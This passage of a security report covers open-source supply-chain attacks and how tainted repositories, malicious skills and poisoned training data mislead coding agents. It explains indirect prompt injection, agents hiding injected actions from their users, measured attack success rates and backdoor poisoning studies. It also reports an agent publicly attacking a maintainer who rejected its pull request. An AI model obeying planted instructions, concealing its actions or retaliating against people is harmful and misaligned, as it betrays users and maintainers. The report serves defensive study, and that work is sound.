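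These cases are little evidence of how often a reviewer would miss a harmful change from a stranger. Wu and Lu, at the University of Minnesota, tried to measure this using the Linux kernel in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. They coined the term "hypocrite commit" for a small patch that fixes a minor problem while introducing a more serious one. In August 2020 they emailed patches to kernel maintainers under false names. The paper describes three, each under five lines long and addressing a real minor bug. They planned to keep the patches in email and out of the kernel, and eventually to contribute proper fixes for the minor bugs.

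They concluded that it was practical for an outsider to introduce vulnerabilities this way, but their patches are weak evidence for that. Even the number of patches took some time to establish. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four between 9 and 21 August, one of them valid. The news site LWN counts five from two sockpuppet accounts, including an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. That fix may be the patch of 4 August in the timeline quoted by Machek (2021) in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, which would reconcile the two counts.

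Three patches therefore contained real bugs. The maintainers rejected all three, but sometimes for unrelated reasons and without spotting the bug. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated and found that none of the buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. Three such rejections can't establish how often review works.

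Wu and Lu's historical figures are more informative. They cover one class of memory bug in patches from January 2015 to August 2020. Of the bugs that were either caught in review or discovered later, maintainers caught 56.6% at baseline and 19.4% in the type of patch that reviewers found hardest. The true rates are probably lower, because bugs that nobody has found yet don't count as misses. Nearly all of these bugs were presumably honest mistakes, so the figures don't directly measure how well reviewers catch deliberate deception. But they show that experienced reviewers of an important project miss a large share of serious bugs, and a library with a single maintainer is unlikely to do better.

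Wu and Lu suggested that contributors agree not to introduce bugs intentionally, but a malicious contributor would readily agree to this. They also suggested verifying contributors' identities, better testing tools, and more incentives for people to become maintainers.

After one of the researchers mentioned on Twitter that a leading security conference had accepted the paper, Sarah Jamie Lewis and several others wrote to the conference's chairs before it was published. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that the study experimented on human subjects, the kernel's developers. One of the signatories later explained in the comments under *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a post on LWN, that wasted time counts as harm when people haven't consented. He added that where asking for consent would ruin a study, an independent committee has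 to oversee it closely, and the researchers can't decide for themselves that it is ethical.

Another commenter thought the comparison with medical experiments was overblown, since companies routinely send their staff fake phishing emails. A third replied that someone senior at the company has approved those tests, and that employees have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of using its systems. That reply seems right, because nobody with authority over the kernel project had approved a test of the maintainers' attention, even though the maintainers had agreed to review patches from strangers.

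The researchers withdrew the paper and apologised for wasting the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission" (letter in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*). The university later called the project "inappropriately designed". Kernel developer Cook (2021) replied to the university in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, where he thanked its researchers for the bugs they had fixed in earlier years and mentioned plans for mentoring.

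By then the experiment had burdened the developers with much more than reading a few short patches. In April 2021 people at the university sent a new batch of poor-quality patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, assumed they were also deceptive and announced that he was banning contributions from the whole university. The board later concluded that the new patches appeared to have been sent in good faith. In the meantime, 85 developers had helped re-review the university's past contributions. Once the maintainers knew that somebody there had deceived them, they could no longer tell whether bad patches were careless or malicious.

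### The axios compromise

axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to request data over the web. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two harmful versions of it. The release series they belonged to typically have over 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, according to Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, an analysis by Google's threat researchers.

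The best account of how this happened is a post-mortem that Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer, published on GitHub. Solar Designer (2026) quoted it at length on a security mailing list in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. About two weeks before the release, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. The attackers invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, active channels, and profiles for its staff and for other open-source maintainers, then arranged a video meeting with what seemed to be several people. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date, and he installed what he took to be the missing part. It was malware that gave the attackers control of his machine, which they used to reach his npm account. He wrote that everything about the approach "looked legit and was done in a professional manner".

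Some reports give dates that differ from Saayman's published timeline. SecurityWeek writes that the hackers had infected his computer roughly two weeks before the attack. Saayman writes that they began approaching him then, and he gives no date for the infection.

The harmful versions appeared at 00:21 and around 01:00 UTC. Many people were watching a package this popular, and outside researchers and users noticed almost at once. They posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used Saayman's account to delete them. At 01:38 another axios collaborator, DigitalBrainJS, publicly proposed marking the versions as unsafe, pointed out the deleted warnings and contacted npm. According to Datadog Security Labs, DigitalBrainJS didn't have the permissions needed to revoke the stolen account's access, so only npm could do it. StepSecurity, a company that sells monitoring for software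 builds, says it also reported the packages to npm. npm removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea, because the malware was an updated version of a program the group had used before and some of the infrastructure overlapped with the group's. According to SC Media, UNC1069 overlaps with Sapphire Sleet, a group that Microsoft and others track.

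Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* lists several targets besides Saayman, including the creators of dotenv and Lodash, two widely used JavaScript packages. The attackers posed as company representatives, recruiters or podcast hosts. Matteo Collina, another maintainer, nearly fell for a Slack message on 2 April. Help Net Security also reports that the attackers tricked Pelle Wessman, who maintains the testing tool Mocha, into downloading malware, while The Hacker News treats the attempts on other maintainers as unsuccessful. Both may be correct, since Wessman may have downloaded the malware without running it. Later, unidentified attackers impersonated a Linux Foundation leader on Slack.

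Investigators have linked more compromises to the same group since then. In June, Microsoft attributed an attack on Mastra, an open-source framework, to Sapphire Sleet, according to *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* (Palmer, 2026). On 20 August, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer in the community around the programming language Rust and altered three packages. *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one of these was in roughly 75% of the cloud environments that run Rust programs. The security company Wiz found that the attack's infrastructure overlapped substantially with that of earlier North Korean operations. Poireault doesn't report how the attacker got into the account, so it isn't yet clear whether anyone cultivated the maintainer.

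### How this differs from earning commit access

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* groups the XZ Utils attack with the compromises of axios and of debug and chalk, two packages from the September 2025 phishing attack, and argues that in each the attacker treated legitimacy as something to use once. Amazon's analysts link the axios, debug and chalk compromises to the same North Korean group with medium confidence, and they may well be right. But the comparison with XZ blurs a distinction that matters to maintainers, because Jia Tan had earned a reputation by working on XZ, while the axios attackers used one that Saayman had earned honestly.

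As with other account thefts, better judgement about contributors would not have helped. The deception concerned an outside company and lasted about two weeks. Saayman had no particular reason to connect a business meeting with the security of axios.

Recovery is also easier after a theft. Saayman could explain what had happened, and everyone could still trust his earlier work. Collin had to review more than a year of Jia Tan's changes because the attacker had written them.

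| Case | Approach | Length | Access gained | Outcome | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Offer to take over an unwanted package | Weeks | Full publishing rights | Code that stole bitcoin reached users | A developer investigating an odd warning |
| F-Droid, 2020 | New search code, with others urging a merge | Probably months | None | Never merged; intent disputed | Maintainers reviewing the code |
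| Linux kernel, 2020 | Researchers' patches under false names | Under three weeks | None | No buggy patch accepted | The researchers announced it |
| OpenJS, 2024 | Emails asking for maintainer status | Not public | None | Attempt failed | The foundation's council |
| axios, 2026 | Fake company and video meeting | About two weeks | Maintainer's computer and npm account | Harmful versions available for almost three hours | Outside researchers and users |
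| Rust packages, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Maintainer's account | Three altered packages | Researchers at Wiz, among others |

### How common are long cons?

If a long con means doing useful work and then misusing the authority gained from it, event-stream is the only one of these cases that might qualify alongside XZ Utils. It qualifies only if right9ctrl's early contributions were substantial. That makes at most two long cons between 2018 and 2026, in an ecosystem of about 12 million packages. If the list were complete, the risk to any single project would be tiny.

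The record of these attacks is almost certainly incomplete, though nobody knows by how much. Developers uncovered the XZ attack while looking into a slow login and the event-stream attack while looking into an odd warning. In neither case had anyone suspected the contributor first. An attacker whose code causes no such problems may never be discovered, and neither may one who is still sending useful patches. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) says that known attempts to backdoor widely used projects "were stopped only by luck and manual review". That slightly overstates the success, since the harmful versions of event-stream and axios reached users before anyone stopped them.

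The count can also be too high. The F-Droid contributor may have been an inexperienced programmer, and the Minnesota patches that provoked the ban appear to have been submitted in good faith. After a famous attack, people look again at pushy users and careless patches, and some of what they find will be ordinary rudeness or poor code.

Amazon's analysts report that supply-chain attacks have become more numerous and more sophisticated since the XZ attack. They also describe attackers who publish a useful package and maintain it for weeks or months before misusing it. They don't say how many of these longer campaigns there have been, and most of the attacks they name began when someone deceived an existing maintainer.

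The axios case suggests why long cons might be rare. Two weeks of deception gave the attackers access to a package with over 100 million weekly downloads, and a group that wants money may need only a few hours of access. Spending years on a project makes more sense for attackers who need to stay unnoticed for a long time, and their attacks are also the least likely to have been discovered.

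## How can a tainted repository mislead a coding agent?

The developers who installed the harmful versions of axios trusted the package's name and had never dealt with the attackers who deceived Saayman. A coding agent that installs axios for someone relies on the same name. It may also read the project's documentation, follow its setup instructions and run its tests, often with nobody watching. Anyone who can change those files can therefore influence what the agent does.

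Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to find out why delivery dates are wrong after 29 February. The agent reads the bug report and the shop's documentation, and looks for an instruction file, in which maintainers tell agents how to work on the project. It installs the packages the shop depends on, including a date library, then runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. Finally, it writes a short summary, which may be all the developer reads. Other people wrote almost everything the agent used, and its model learned to program partly from public code. A repository is tainted if it contains material meant to harm or mislead the people or agents that use it.

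### Why text in a file can act as an instruction

A language model takes in one long sequence of text and continues it. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent assembles the start of that sequence. It begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the agent's maker, followed by any rules and skills the user has added, and then the user's request. The model generates a request for an action, such as opening a file. The agent carries it out, adds the result to the text, and sends all of it back to the model. By the time the agent gets to the date bug, the text may contain thousands of lines from the repository around the developer's one-sentence request.

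Labels in the model's input mark which parts came from the user and which came from a file, and AI companies train their models to give the user's words priority. That priority is only a learned tendency, so a sentence in a file that reads like an instruction can still sway the model, which is why prompt injection works. Researchers call the injection indirect when it arrives in outside material such as an email, a web page or a code file.

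The SQL injection vulnerability that F-Droid's maintainers caught in 2020 has a similar cause. A vulnerable program sends an outsider's input to the database in the same string as its own command, so the database can run the input as part of the command. Programmers solved that problem by sending the two separately. Language models have no equally clean fix, because a model has to interpret a file to work on it. Researchers have proposed designs that restrict what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text, but according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

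Instruction files make the problem harder because the agent is supposed to follow some instructions that come from the repository and not from the user, such as which test command to run. A model therefore can't be safe just by ignoring every instruction it finds in a file. It has to judge whether each instruction serves the user, much as Collin had to judge Jia Tan's patches.

The user may not notice when that judgement fails. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that an agent can carry out an attacker's instruction and then give a final answer that doesn't mention it. Most agents record every action, but the records are so long and complicated that few people could check them effectively.

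### What the agent reads, runs and installs

Anyone with an account can open an issue or comment on a pull request in most public projects, so an attacker can put text in front of an agent without any standing in the project. Documentation and instruction files are better protected because a maintainer has to accept changes to them. An agent that reads any of this material relies on the author's good faith, and the possible harm depends on what the agent has permission to do. It might send passwords to a stranger or delete files. Dziemian and colleagues also describe an agent that is supposed to fix a bug but inserts a backdoor instead. The developer using the agent would then submit malicious code under their own name, and the project's reviewers would have no reason to distrust them.

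Makers of coding tools have had to fix such flaws. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges prompt-injection problems in two of the company's tools. If a user had a chat session open and the tool accessed a malicious file, the tool could run certain commands without asking for confirmation.

Tests and build scripts pose a different kind of risk because they can do harm without misleading the model. An agent that runs a project's tests is executing the project's code, which can do whatever the agent's account allows. The agent is therefore relying on the maintainers and on everyone whose changes they have merged. Sometimes opening the project is enough to run its code. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins that allowed commands in a malicious project's configuration files to run automatically. The editor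 first asked the user whether to trust the project, which is some protection, but most people who have just downloaded a project to work on it will presumably say yes.

Agents also install packages and skills. A package carries the same risks for an agent as for a person. A skill, which is a newer kind of add-on, is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent how to do a particular task. Developers share skills through public marketplaces, much as they share packages. An installed skill typically has the same access to the computer as the user. The agent relies on the skill's author and on whatever checks the marketplace makes.

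Attackers soon began using skills to spread malware. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the first coordinated malware campaign to use them came to light in February 2026, with more than 30 malicious skills aimed at users of Claude Code and OpenClaw, two popular agents. Many of these skills relied on prompt injection, which ordinary malware scanners often can't detect because the harmful part is plain English. The OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026) reports that hundreds of malicious skills were uploaded to ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace.

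The share of skills that are malicious is uncertain. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and confirmed that 76 (about 1.9%) contained malicious instructions. Another security company, ESET, examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. That is about one in 300, although ESET considered more than 25,000 suspicious. The companies examined different collections and probably defined "malicious" differently. At either rate, a user who installs a few dozen skills without checking them is taking a real risk.

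### An approval that goes out of date

A developer who reads a skill carefully before installing it has checked only the version that existed that day. One attacker exploited this limit in July 2026.

On 2 July, someone using the name karli-paperclip copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published the copy under a very similar name. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by Zenity, the security company that uncovered the campaign, reconstructs what followed. On 5 July, the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, Vercel's public marketplace. Their text still matched the originals, so anyone who read them then would have found nothing wrong. On 11 July, the attacker added instructions that led agents to run a program that steals passwords and access keys. The skills were eighth on the marketplace's trending list that day and kept trending throughout July. Vercel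 and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs. That figure adds up several related skills and can count the same user many times, so it is not a count of victims, and Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack affected. The counter was also a poor guide to quality. One of the skills showed 2,264 installs on the day it was first listed, when the copy was three days old, so probably few of those installs followed a careful look.

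The same attacker also published two harmful packages on PyPI, the Python registry. Outside researchers and automated scanners found one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. Security companies have watched PyPI for years, but nobody was yet watching skills as closely.

Like a long con, this attack was hard to guard against because the harmful material arrived after people had decided to trust the source. It was not a long con in the full sense, since the attacker did no useful work and waited only six days, and the trick of a look-alike name is much older than AI. In the XZ case, the gap between trust and harm lasted years. A company that reviewed XZ Utils in 2021 would have correctly found a sound project with an honest maintainer. By March 2024 that review would have been useless, although the name, the website and one of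 the maintainers were the same.

Agents make stale approvals more dangerous because they act on whatever a project contains when they read it. A person who has used a library for years may have skimmed its setup instructions once and never opened them again. An agent may reread them for every task, so a change can take effect on its next task, even if the developer hasn't thought about the library since choosing it. Someone with Jia Tan's authority could change the documentation, the instruction file, the tests and the release archive, all of which the agent's user would have approved long before the changes.

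Malicious skills can also remain on users' computers after a marketplace stops distributing them, because the marketplace usually can't delete installed copies. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people who had installed the skills remained at risk until they deleted them by hand. The container images that still held the XZ backdoor in 2025 posed much the same problem.

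### Attacks on the coding tools themselves

Coding agents were central to three supply-chain attacks in 2025 and 2026. In each, the attacker used a credential that let them change or publish the software, and no maintainer had knowingly granted them that access.

The first target was Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. AWS explains in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that one of its build systems held a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the automated release process then included it in version 1.84.0. Johnivan reports in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (2025) that the hacker made the commit on 13 July as a warning about Amazon's security.

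Press accounts say the planted material was addressed to the AI, a detail the AWS bulletin leaves out. According to McLaughlin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, it told the assistant to delete data from customers' computers. AWS says that the code reached users but couldn't run because of a syntax error, and that it changed nothing in any customer's systems. So the attacker's own error, deliberate or not, prevented the damage. Reviewers should have had a chance to stop the change before release, but the automated process didn't give them one.

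In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a set of build tools with about six million installs a week. According to Nx's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), a flaw in the project's automatic checks on pull requests let the attackers steal the token for publishing to npm. Their malicious versions were available for four hours. These versions searched each user's computer for sensitive data and uploaded what they found to public GitHub repositories. They also tried to use AI tools already installed on the computer, such as Claude and Gemini. The attackers already had code running on the machine and wanted to use an assistant that the developer had trusted with access to files, rather than mislead an agent that was reading their repository. Strumpflohner doesn't say how often this worked.

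The Nx team could tell something was wrong because the malicious packages lacked provenance, the verifiable record of how a package was built, but npm let people install them anyway. Nx already required the designated owners of each part of the code to approve pull requests. Strumpflohner concedes that reviews "might miss important parts" and argues that a project has to limit the damage when they do.

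The third case did less harm. On 17 February 2026, someone used a compromised publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool for Cline, a coding agent. According to OSV's security advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the release also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated agent. Cline's statements, as reported by The Hacker News (2026), agree with the advisory. The version was available for about eight hours, Cline's editor extensions were not affected, and the maintainers saw no malicious behaviour. Still, users who installed the release got a second agent they had not agreed to, and whoever held the token could have installed something much worse.

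### How often attacks succeed in tests

Nobody reports the attacks that fail, so researchers can't use real incidents to work out how often an agent resists. They have measured it directly instead, and the results range from zero to more than 80%.

The highest figures come from an early study, *Your AI, My Shell* (2025). It tested 314 prepared injections in the rule files that tell an agent how to behave, mostly on the AI code editor Cursor. Success rates ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five kinds of programming project. These rates are for 2025 tools and for files that an agent is meant to follow, where one would expect it to be least likely to reject an injected instruction.

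Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, and some of those used copies of real open-source repositories. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the model do something harmful without revealing it in the final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, more capable models were only slightly more resistant.

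Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on the models' single-turn vulnerability, because the competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates average over clumsy and clever attempts, and a small number of skilled people influenced the results disproportionately. An attacker with good material and time to refine it could do better than the average, so I would treat "upper bound" with some caution.

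 The figures are best read as a rough guide to which models resist better.

Zhu and colleagues tested harmful code more than persuasive text. They altered copies of 20 real open-source projects and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, to do ordinary tasks in them. They varied the task, the wording of the request, and the skills and rules supplied across 1,920 runs. They counted an attack as successful if a secret they had planted on the machine reached their mock attacker's server.

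The agent's task made the most difference to whether the secret leaked. It leaked in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% when asked to set up the project, 14.8% when asked to add a feature, and 8.6% when asked to fix a bug. The highest rate is more than five times the lowest, although the paper's abstract gives the difference as 4.5-fold. Agents asked to run tests also raised fewer warnings than those asked to set up a project, even when they had opened the altered file. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent treats setup files as something to inspect and test files as something to run. This explanation fits the results, and many human programmers have the same habit.

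Very short, vague requests led to somewhat fewer successful attacks. The researchers suggest that the agent may explore more thoroughly and find the harmful files, but also, in contradiction, that it may do less work and never reach them. In the case they examined closely, the agent took 37 actions instead of 52, which supports the second explanation and suggests that a vague request is not much of a defence.

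Giving the agent explicit security rules produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the agent gave the warning after the harmful code had run. Limits on what the agent can do would not depend on it noticing the attack in time.

Running tests was also the riskiest job for the three other combinations that Zhu and colleagues tried, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. They measured only data theft, and every agent could act without human approval. A developer who has to approve commands might stop some of these attacks, or might approve every command out of habit.

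Newer models have done better against injected text, at least in Anthropic's published figures for its Claude models. VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder report the following results.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
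| Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

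Only rows from the same test are comparable. Opus 4.8 has a worse coding figure than the older Opus 4.6, most likely because its test was harder. Where two models were given the same test, the newer one resisted better. A model can also be nearly immune in one setting and easy to mislead in another, so a good coding score doesn't show how well an agent will resist when it also operates a browser or reads email.

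In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It also reported that the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A long con depends on misplaced trust in someone's authority, and a model can get better at ignoring suspicious text without getting better at judging whether to trust that authority.

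### Poisoned training data

A tainted repository could also affect an agent that never opens it, if an AI company used the repository to train the agent's model. Everyone who uses the model then relies on the many people whose public work went into the training data, and on the company's efforts to filter it. An attacker could use the repository to plant a backdoor in the model, meaning a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a coding agent might write insecure code in certain projects.

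Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise, but 100 were not.

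In this study, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the largest model, the 250 documents were just 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they used fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

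The study doesn't show that one malicious project could corrupt a coding model, even though many software projects contain more than 250 files. It didn't try to make any model write insecure code, and producing gibberish is much simpler than adding a plausible flaw to a working program at the right moment. Souly and colleagues say that future work should test backdoors in agents and whether more complicated behaviour takes more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

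In the experiments, every poisoned document reached the model, but AI companies filter the data they collect. Anthropic, for example, says it removes duplicates and uses classifiers. Nobody outside the companies knows how well this filtering would work against a deliberate attack. For now, poisoned training data is a plausible way to compromise a coding agent, while tainted packages and skills have already reached users.

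### Is an agent easier to deceive than a hurried person?

Nobody has tested people and agents on the same tainted repositories with the same deadline. Zhu and colleagues tested no human developers. The available evidence suggests that how agents compare with people depends on the kind of deception.

When the danger is in code that the user has asked to run, an agent is probably no worse than a hurried developer who runs a project's tests without reading them. That developer has no protection if the tests are malicious, while Codex lost the secret in a little under half of such runs. In the others, it sometimes noticed the problem and sometimes never ran the harmful part. A careful person who read every test first would do better, but hardly anyone does that for a project they have used for years.

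Agents also have the advantage of not getting bored. Wu and Lu found that even the Linux kernel's experienced reviewers miss many serious bugs. An agent can read every line of a long change, and it could also check every release archive against an independent build, as Collin once did. These tests don't show whether it would recognise a flaw that someone had deliberately disguised.

Agents are more vulnerable than people to injected text. A programmer would be alarmed by a code comment telling them to send their passwords to a stranger, but the same comment can sometimes work on a model. People also follow bad instructions when the setting seems right, as Saayman did. However, his attackers had to spend two weeks on him alone, whereas a single piece of planted text can reach every agent that reads the repository.

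This makes even low failure rates matter. If an injection worked 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the competition, and a thousand agents read it, about five would obey. The actual number could be very different, because a given injection tends either to work well on a model or to fail almost always. Human reviewers at different projects tend to make different mistakes, but Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on several families of models and in 21 of their 41 scenarios.

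Hurried people also increasingly work with agents, and the developer at the online shop sees only the agent's summary. The files themselves and Jia Tan's evasive answers could have made Collin suspicious. A developer who reads only "fixed the date bug, all tests pass" has neither clue.

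## Are AI agents already building reputations as contributors?

Suppose the online shop's agent traces the leap-year bug to the date library itself. It writes a fix and opens a pull request, and the library's maintainer has to decide what to do with it. Maintainers of popular projects now routinely make such decisions. Usually a developer is using the agent as a tool and gets any credit for the fix.

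In 2026, a few agents began to act under their own names. In February, one of them got code into well-known projects within two weeks of opening its account and used those contributions to look for paid work. The same month, another agent published an attack on a maintainer who had closed its pull request. In May, a swarm of agents uploaded so much junk to the RubyGems package registry that it stopped accepting new users for four days. None of these was a long con, because no agent earned authority over a project and then misused it.

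### Counting pull requests from agents

Most of the statistics come from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents wrote on GitHub. It contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026), one of many studies that use it. Researchers mostly work with a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the smaller set, or about 65%, followed by GitHub's Copilot (4,970), Devin (4,827), Cursor (1,541) and Claude Code (459).

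These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). Coding agents have since improved a great deal and gained far more users. But studies published as late as October 2026 still rely on AIDev, so even the newest papers describe the agents of mid-2025.

AIDev identifies agents' pull requests by accounts that belong to a particular agent, labels that an agent's platform adds, or commit metadata that indicates a non-human author. All three depend on the work being marked as an agent's, so the total is a minimum and can't show how many agents pass as people.

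A mark also doesn't show how much of the work the agent did. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) left out Codex, the most prolific of the five, because its pull requests carry only a label and the researchers couldn't tell what Codex had contributed to each fix.

Many of these agents were also working at a maintainer's request. With Copilot, for example, a maintainer assigns a reported problem to the agent, which writes a fix and opens the pull request, so the maintainer knows where the code came from. The dataset therefore shows that agents write a lot of open-source code, but it gives little evidence of whether they earn trust for themselves.

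### How often projects accept them

Maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. In the fairest comparison, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of human ones. Both groups came from the same developers and projects, according to the research overview in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), so reviewers can't have favoured the human ones just because better-known people submitted them. In both groups, more than half of the merged pull requests went in unchanged.

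Other studies give much lower figures. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covered projects with at least 500 stars. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) averaged each agent's results across task types. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) included only pull requests that someone other than their creator had reviewed or commented on.

| Study | Pull requests counted | Result |
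|---|---|---|
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | Claude Code | 83.8% merged |
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | Human, same authors and projects | 91.0% merged |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 11,048 closed, several agents | 61.3% merged |
| *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* | 3,225 bug fixes, four agents | 46.4% rejected |
| *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* | Codex | 83% accepted |
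| *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* | Copilot | 45% accepted |
| *Comparing AI Coding Agents* | Copilot, closed and discussed | 68.0% accepted |

The two Copilot acceptance rates come from the same dataset but differ by 23 percentage points because they cover different selections of pull requests. The lower one probably includes pull requests that were still open or that nobody had looked at. An agent's acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pull requests it covers. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* also warns against ranking the agents, because the data cover 13 weeks of Cursor's activity and 32 of Devin's.

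*Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study that examined rejected pull requests by hand and found that most had failed for ordinary reasons: reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they broke the build or the tests. Abandonment is unsurprising when an agent can write a change in minutes and a volunteer needs an evening to check it.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* excluded 1,249 of its 11,048 pull requests, about one in nine, because no human had commented on them. Somebody may still have read the code before merging or closing these pull requests, but a later reader has no way to check.

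Agents can also produce a lot of work without anyone having to trust a new contributor. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a maintainer of packages on CPAN, the main archive of Perl software, describes setting up an agent to work through a queue of tasks, even while he slept. He reviewed and merged 575 of its pull requests across 20 repositories and published 58 releases. The work fixed memory leaks, security holes and bugs that had gone unfixed for years.

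He wrote the post partly to answer people who thought he had let an AI put unchecked code into important Perl software. Their worry is understandable, because 575 changes in three weeks is about 27 a day, which leaves less than 20 minutes for each even if he spent eight hours a day on nothing else. But Perl's users know who approved the changes. He already had authority over these packages, and his reputation suffers if something goes wrong.

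### Kai Gritun

The GitHub account Kai Gritun was different because nobody knew who was behind it. It was created on 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. That is about seven a day, and most of the repositories got only one.

The agent's merged work included changes to well-known projects such as Nx, a set of build tools that attackers had compromised six months earlier, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, which checks JavaScript code for common mistakes. By the time the account attracted attention, 22 projects had accepted 23 of its commits.

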